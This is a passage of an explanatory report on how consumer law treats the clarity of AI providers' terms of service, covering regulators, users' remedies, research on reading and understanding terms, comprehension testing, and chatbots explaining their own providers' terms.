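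Authorities elsewhere have mostly acted on what AI companies tell people outside the contract. Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case in 2025 over how clearly the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek warned users that answers could be false. It closed the case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission issued a general warning in February 2024, rather than bringing a case against a particular provider, that quietly changing terms to allow AI training on customers' data could be unfair or deceptive.

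No consumer authority appears to have formally ruled that an AI provider's terms of service are too unclear. The data protection decisions against OpenAI and others rested on a different duty. Even so, providers cannot assume that authorities are ignoring their contracts.

### What an individual user can gain

A user cannot get money just by showing that a term is unclear. Unclear wording helps the user mainly when it leads to a more favourable reading of the term, or when it contributes to a finding that the term is unfair.

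Suppose a provider closes a subscriber's account over a record of poker losses, and a court holds that the provider's gambling ban does not cover this. The provider has broken the contract by closing the account without a valid reason, and the subscriber can claim for the loss. If the account was on a £20 monthly plan and closed ten days into a 30-day month, the unused part is worth about £13. The fee for starting a claim would probably be higher, although a successful claimant can usually recover it.

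If a term is unfair, the provider has to repay money that the user paid under it. For an AI subscription, that might be a cancellation fee or a price increase. Users can argue that a term is unfair in a claim or as a defence if the provider sues them. Even if neither side raises the issue, a court must consider whether a contract term is fair, provided it has enough information. This duty helps people who represent themselves, but it does not apply to consumer notices.

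The main risk for a consumer who sues is legal costs, which may include some of the provider's if the consumer loses. However, claims in England and Wales of up to £10,000 normally go to the small claims track, where each side usually pays its own lawyers. Pursuing a company in Delaware or Dublin also takes work. The UK has no general equivalent of a US class action for unfair terms, so users cannot easily share these burdens.

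Users could lose things worth far more than a month's fee, such as two years of saved conversations or, with Google, possibly access to email. Courts can award damages for losses caused by a breach of contract, but the user would have to prove the value of a lost conversation. Getting the account back is often more important, and a provider's appeal process is likely to be quicker than a court.

Complaining to the CMA is free and may help other users more than the person who complains. The CMA does not represent individuals, but it can order refunds for everyone affected, as it did for StubHub's customers. New rules on subscription contracts should also help paying users from January 2027, because the government intends the rules to give customers better information and make cancelling easier.

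### New York's law and the UK's compared

The table shows the consequences of unclear wording alone, not of unfairness.

| | New York, section 5-702 | 1999 Regulations | UK law now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Clear and coherent, with everyday words and headings | Plain, intelligible language | Plain and intelligible language, and legible |
| Enforcer | Consumers and the attorney general | OFT, regulators, trading standards and Which?, but mainly where the term was also unfair | The CMA by itself, or the CMA and other bodies through the courts |
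| Penalty | $50 plus actual damages, with penalties in class actions limited to $10,000 | None | Up to 10% of global turnover or £300,000, whichever is greater |
| Defence | An attempt in good faith to comply removes the $50 penalty | None specified | None specified, though settling reduces a fine |

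## Whether clearer terms are read and understood

Hardly anyone opens the terms of an online service. Among people who read them, plainer wording has improved understanding in some experiments and made no difference in others. Short explanations placed where people are already looking have worked better, though each covers only a few terms.

### How many people open the terms

The best evidence of whether people ordinarily read terms comes from software shoppers. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read at most a small part of it.

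The study tested a common argument against regulating standard terms, that a few careful buyers are enough to deter sellers from using unfair ones. At the rate it found, one or two thousand of every million new ChatGPT users would open the terms. OpenAI could lose all of them with little effect on its business.

People who do see the terms rarely spend long on them. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 people to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Its terms would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read, but participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93% agreed to them. The terms let NameDrop share data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and claimed the user's first-born child as payment. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that 98% of participants missed these clauses.

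According to York University's *Service agreement sees internet users consenting to give up a kidney* (2022), 83.4% of participants in a later study of older adults accepted a clause that demanded a kidney or another body part. Some may have noticed the clause and assumed that nobody would enforce it, so accepting it does not prove that a participant missed it.

A trial for Ofcom is closer to the case of an AI provider's usage policy because it concerned a platform's rules of conduct. The Behavioural Insights Team, a research company that began as a UK government unit, ran the trial and reported it in *Increasing engagement with Terms and Conditions* (2024). In the trial, 3,515 UK adults used a simulated social media platform with a feed of 24 posts, eight of which broke the platform's rules.

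| What participants saw | Share who opened the rules |
|---|---|
| An ordinary link at sign-up | 3.0% |
| A message at sign-up that the rules keep people safe | 1.9% |
| A link at sign-up to "Dos and Don'ts" | 4.7% |
| The safety message at sign-up and again while using the feed | 7.3% |
| The "Dos and Don'ts" link at sign-up and again while using the feed | 9.2% |

Reminding people of the rules while they used the platform roughly tripled the number who opened them, but more than nine in ten still did not. The reminders also made people more likely to remember that the platform had rules. However, participants reported and reposted bad content about as often as before.

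Of those who never opened the rules, 36% said they assumed the rules would be the same as on other platforms. That assumption is reasonable for a ban on fraud, but it would mislead Claude users about the ban on cruelty to the software, which few other services have.

### Plainer wording for people who do read

Jeffrey Davis, a law professor, found in 1977 that consumers understood a simplified credit contract better than a standard one. In *Comprehension of legal contracts by non-experts* (1994), Masson and Waldron rewrote standard contracts in stages to find out which changes helped. Removing archaic words made little difference, but simpler vocabulary and sentence structure helped readers to paraphrase the text and answer questions about it. Even so, readers of the plainest versions failed to understand a good deal of the text, partly because the legal ideas were difficult or conflicted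 with what people believed the law to be.

Martínez, Mollica and Gibson reached a more optimistic conclusion in 2022. According to JD Supra's *Limit the Legalese*, they searched millions of words of legal and other writing for the features that set legal texts apart, and found that contracts were full of jargon and long definitions inserted mid-sentence. In experiments, 184 readers understood and remembered less of the excerpts with these features than of plain versions with the same content. The mid-sentence definitions caused the most trouble.

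A follow-up study tested 105 US lawyers. They did better than the general public, but they too understood plain versions better, according to Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*. MIT News' *Even lawyers don’t like legalese* reports that the lawyers considered the simplified documents just as enforceable. This is some reassurance for companies that fear losing the settled meaning of traditional terms if they write in plain language, the objection New York's lawyers raised in the 1970s.

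Experiments commissioned by the UK government's business department were less encouraging. In 2018 the Behavioural Insights Team tested versions of fictitious companies' terms on 7,953 people. Each participant saw one version of a document, then answered eight multiple-choice questions about it, with a small payment for each correct answer. The team's *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019) gives the method and results.

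In one experiment the researchers cut a mobile phone contract from 1,440 words to 700. In another they rewrote a room-sharing website's terms with shorter words and sentences, which lowered the estimated reading level from a university graduate's to a 14-year-old's. Neither change significantly improved the average score.

However, the people who read the shorter phone contract felt more confident that they had understood it. A provider that asks users whether its new terms are clearer may therefore get a misleading answer.

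Among people with no qualifications beyond GCSEs, the exams that most pupils in England take at 16, those who saw the simpler room-sharing terms scored 16.9% higher. The researchers warned against relying on this result because they had decided on the analysis after seeing the data, it involved only 599 people, and the effect disappeared when they included people with A-levels. If the effect is real, an average score across all readers could hide a benefit to those who most need it.

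These results may be consistent with the earlier ones. Martínez and his colleagues used short excerpts and removed the constructions that made them hard to understand. The UK participants had to find and remember eight facts in a document of about 1,000 words or more, and simpler sentences may not help much with that.

The method of rewriting also affects understanding. *Improving consumer understanding of contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), the Behavioural Insights Team's guide for businesses based on this research, describes a study of documents about social services. Rewriting the documents to lower their estimated reading age did not improve understanding, but having professional writers make them as clear as possible did.

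### Summaries, icons and prompts

The same UK experiments tested how terms are presented as well as how they are worded. The percentages in the table are changes in the number of correct answers, compared with people who saw the ordinary version.

| Document | Change | Effect on understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing shop's returns terms | Four key terms as questions and answers at the checkout | Up 36% |
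| Clothing shop's returns terms | Four key terms with icons at the checkout | Up 34% |
| Clothing shop's returns terms | Full terms in a scrolling box instead of behind a link | Up 26% |
| Price comparison site's privacy policy | Pop-up explanations as people typed in their details | Up 9% |
| Price comparison site's privacy policy | Summary points that expand when clicked | No significant change |
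| Social media privacy policy of 1,900 words | Icons throughout the text | Down 8% |
| Phone contract | Shorter text with a summary table at the top | Up 7% for terms in the table, down 7% for the rest |
| Room-sharing terms | Worked examples of four terms | Up 10% for those four terms, no significant change overall |

The checkout summaries worked best, mostly because they put the answers to half the questions on a page people had to look at anyway. This is a good reason to use them, but it means that what people learn depends on which terms the provider chooses to summarise. In the phone contract, readers learned less about the terms the summary table left out, so an AI provider that summarised its prices but not its rule on feedback could make users less likely to learn that rule.

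Even with the question-and-answer summary, participants got only 58% of the answers right, up from 42%. They also had more reason to concentrate than most customers, because they knew they would be tested and paid for correct answers. Real shoppers would probably learn less from every version.

The gain from pop-ups was small, from 42% to 46%. This matters because a pop-up beside the feedback button is one of the simplest improvements Anthropic or Google could make. However, the pop-ups in the experiment explained several routine uses of data, while a warning on the feedback button would explain one surprising consequence. Whether that works better would need testing.

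The price comparison site's icons improved understanding by about 7% but made people trust the company less. The researchers suggested that one icon, a pound sign, had made it clearer that the company earned money from people's data. If so, a provider whose business depends on users' data may have a commercial reason not to explain this well.

Two techniques made people more likely to open a shop's privacy policy. The share who opened it rose from 16% to 34% with a note that it took less than five minutes to read, and to 23% with a note that this was the last chance to read it before signing up. The government guide recommends both. It also advises firms to judge a policy by asking real customers questions about it, rather than by its reading age.

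The British Standards Institution has since published its own guidance on making online terms easier to understand. A respondent to the CMA's consultation said that the government's 2019 guide had influenced this guidance, and that the guidance covers accessibility and transparency but not fairness. The CMA says the two documents cover a similar range of techniques. Firms have to pay for the British Standards document, so a small AI company could sensibly start with the government's guide, which is free.

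### The length and readability of AI providers' terms

All of these experiments used other companies' documents, and most of those were short. The longest, the social media privacy policy, had about 1,900 words, which is the length of OpenAI's usage policies alone. At 265 words a minute, the speed that the 2019 guide recommends for estimates, the documents compare as follows:

| Document | Approximate words | Reading time |
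|---|---|---|
| Google's prohibited use policy | Under 400 | Under 2 minutes |
| OpenAI's usage policies | 1,900 | 7 minutes |
| OpenAI's terms, usage policies and service terms | 8,000 | 30 minutes |
| Anthropic's consumer terms and usage policy | 10,000 | 38 minutes |

Google could truthfully add a "2 min read" label to its policy, and the evidence suggests this would persuade more people to open it. The researchers did not know whether a label such as "15 min read" would help or put people off. A "30 min read" label on OpenAI's or Anthropic's usage policy would be unlikely to attract many readers, but either company could write a one-page summary of its policy and label that instead.

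Readability scores are less informative. OpenAI's sentence "The law of the jurisdiction where you are a resident will govern these Terms" has 14 words and 20 syllables, which gives it a Flesch score of about 72, well above the usual plain English threshold of 60. Yet "jurisdiction" will mean little to many readers.

Anthropic's training clause has 70 words in two sentences. Sentences that long would limit its score to about 44 even if its words were as short as those of typical plain English. The clearer version proposed for it has 155 words in eight sentences and 194 syllables, and scores about 81. The UK experiments suggest that this gap in scores is weak evidence that users would understand the clearer version better. If the longer version is better, that is probably because it tells users what happens when they press a thumbs-down button, which the formula cannot measure.

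### How a provider could test its terms

An AI provider could run the kind of comprehension test the Behavioural Insights Team used without much difficulty. It would recruit people similar to its users, show each group a different version of the terms, and ask every group the same questions. One group should see the real sign-up screen and be free to ignore the links, since most users do.

The questions should be about what would happen to the user, because people can often repeat a clause without understanding it. For example:

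- You have turned training off in Claude, and you press thumbs-down because one answer has a wrong date. May Anthropic train its models on the rest of that chat?
- You want Google to stop training on your Gemini chats but keep your chat history. Can you do both?
- You ask ChatGPT to explain the odds on a horse race. Could OpenAI close your account for this?

The answer is yes to the first question and no to the second. The third has no certain answer under OpenAI's current wording, so nobody could mark responses to it. A provider writing such a test would discover this problem before recruiting anyone, and would have to decide what its rule meant.

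A large AI company could easily afford to test its terms this way. The Behavioural Insights Team generally used 300 to 600 people per version and paid each around £1.20, plus up to £1.60 for correct answers. At those rates, testing two versions on 600 people each would cost at most about £3,400 in payments, plus the time needed to design the test.

The Register (2007) reported that two official British bodies, the Better Regulation Executive and the National Consumer Council, wanted the government to test information on consumers before requiring businesses to provide it. The OECD's *Improving Online Disclosures with Behavioural Insights* has an annex on how to do such testing. Since 2023 the FCA has required financial firms to test important communications with customers where appropriate.

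The CMA declined to prescribe such tests in its 2026 guidance because the transparency requirement is a principle rather than a fixed procedure. This is reasonable, since the law applies to small businesses such as kennels and corner shops as well as to OpenAI.

A required test would also need a pass mark, which is hard to set when the best version of a simple returns policy produced 58% correct answers. The legal standard of the average consumer does not provide one, because it is not based on a sample's average score. A court could decide that an attentive consumer would have understood a clause that half the participants got wrong.

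However, the CMA also says that consumers' understanding of a term's effects is an important indicator of transparency. A provider that had tested its terms with users and changed them in response would have good evidence to show the CMA. If the tests showed that users misunderstood the terms and the provider changed nothing, the results would count against it, so some companies may prefer not to test.

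### Asking a chatbot about its own terms

AI providers can use their own chatbots to explain their terms to users, an option other businesses have only recently gained. A user can ask ChatGPT what OpenAI's terms say about refunds, and it can search an 8,000-word contract in seconds and answer in ordinary language. It can also rephrase the answer for a 13-year-old or apply it to the user's situation.

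Chatbots have sometimes misstated company policies. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow this. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him and rejected its suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

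In April 2025 the support bot for Cursor, an AI coding tool, wrongly told customers that they could use a subscription on only one device. Some cancelled before the company explained the mistake and apologised.

These incidents do not give an error rate, and models have become much more capable since. A provider could measure the rate cheaply by asking its own chatbot the questions from a comprehension test, many times and in different wordings, and checking the answers against the contract.

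Even a chatbot that reads the terms accurately may describe an old version if it answers from memory. For example, it could give a user who asks about medical advice the broad rule of October 2025, which OpenAI has since narrowed. The chatbot should therefore look up the current text each time and quote the clause it relies on, so that users can check its answer.

The chatbot also cannot reliably answer a question that the contract leaves open. If a user asks whether betting tips are allowed, a confident yes or no would hide that OpenAI has not said. The most helpful reply would be that the rule is unclear. If OpenAI kept track of such questions, it would also learn which terms to fix.

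Users also have to know what to ask, and few would think to ask Claude whether pressing thumbs-down cancels their privacy setting. The expandable summary in the UK experiments had a similar weakness. People had to click seven times to see what other participants saw at once, and they learned no more from it.

If a provider's chatbot explains the terms wrongly, its answer could bind the provider. Under section 50 of the 2015 Act, what a trader tells a consumer about a service can become a term of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when making a decision. A provider would reply that it had warned users on the same screen that the chatbot can make mistakes, and the section allows a trader to qualify a statement this way. It is also uncertain whether a chatbot counts as a service under the Act or as digital content, which has different rules. Until a court decides, users should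 treat a chatbot's explanation as a guide to the relevant clause, and providers should still make the clause itself clear.

### The case against disclosure duties

A duty to write terms clearly may seem pointless if so few people read them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) that requiring businesses to give people information is the most common way of protecting people's choices, and that it fails. One reason is that a single disclosure can contain more than a reader can absorb. Another is that people receive too many disclosures to read them all, even if each were short.

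Standardised disclosures can also be hard to understand. US law makes credit card companies present a card's main costs in a box with a set format. American Banker's *For many borrowers, Truth in Lending Act disclosures aren't enough* reports a study that showed the box to more than 650 consumers and found that many could not understand it.

Other evidence is more favourable when the disclosure is short. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Consumers benefit from simplified information disclosure* (2020) examined advertisements for consumer credit, which by law must include standard financial information. Consumers did better with less of this information, as long as the key facts about the loan remained.

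In *The No-Reading Problem* (2014), Ayres and Schwartz proposed no longer expecting people to read whole contracts. Sellers would instead have to find out what consumers expect, and could enforce an unexpected and unfavourable term only if it appeared in a standard warning box. Terms that met expectations would be left out so that the box did not fill up with routine information.

For Gemini, such a box might warn that repeated violations can affect the user's whole Google account, and for Claude it might contain the rule on feedback. UK courts already give firms a reason to make surprising terms prominent, since a firm that hides one risks losing the right to enforce it. The proposal would go further by requiring evidence of what consumers expect, which judges now have to infer.

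The critics are right about sign-up, but people also read terms later. A subscriber whose account has been closed has a strong reason to look for the clause on appeals, and may read only that one. One experiment gave people a real incentive to look up their rights. They read, remembered and understood more of the terms when the researchers had improved the presentation.

Unread terms also affect people after something goes wrong. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) reports four studies on people who discover that a seller has deceived them. Clauses they had ignored when signing still harmed them, because consumers tend to believe that the small print binds them even when the law would not enforce it. Clearer wording might not correct that belief, and a plainly worded unfair clause could even strengthen it, which is a good reason to enforce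 the fairness test alongside the transparency requirement.

Blasie accepts that consumers do not read contracts and cannot negotiate them. He thinks contracts should be understandable anyway, because people have not really agreed to a contract unless they had the opportunity to understand it.

A few careful readers can help other users, even if they are too few to affect a company's sales. Journalists, campaigners and researchers read AI providers' terms and report what they find, and a journalist who quotes a clear clause can reach far more users than will ever open the document. In June 2026, Anthropic changed its hidden safeguards after people who had read its technical documentation objected publicly.

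The confusion over OpenAI's rule on legal and medical advice suggests that these readers need plain language, even though many of them are experts. A clearer sentence would have prevented much of the confusion, even among people who would not have read the policy themselves.

Clear terms also help courts and regulators. In the *Durber* case the judge had to reconcile the game rules with the company's general terms before he could decide who had won the jackpot. Clear terms make such decisions easier to predict, so a customer may not have to sue. They also help the CMA identify unfair clauses, which may be why some businesses have been slow to write clear terms.
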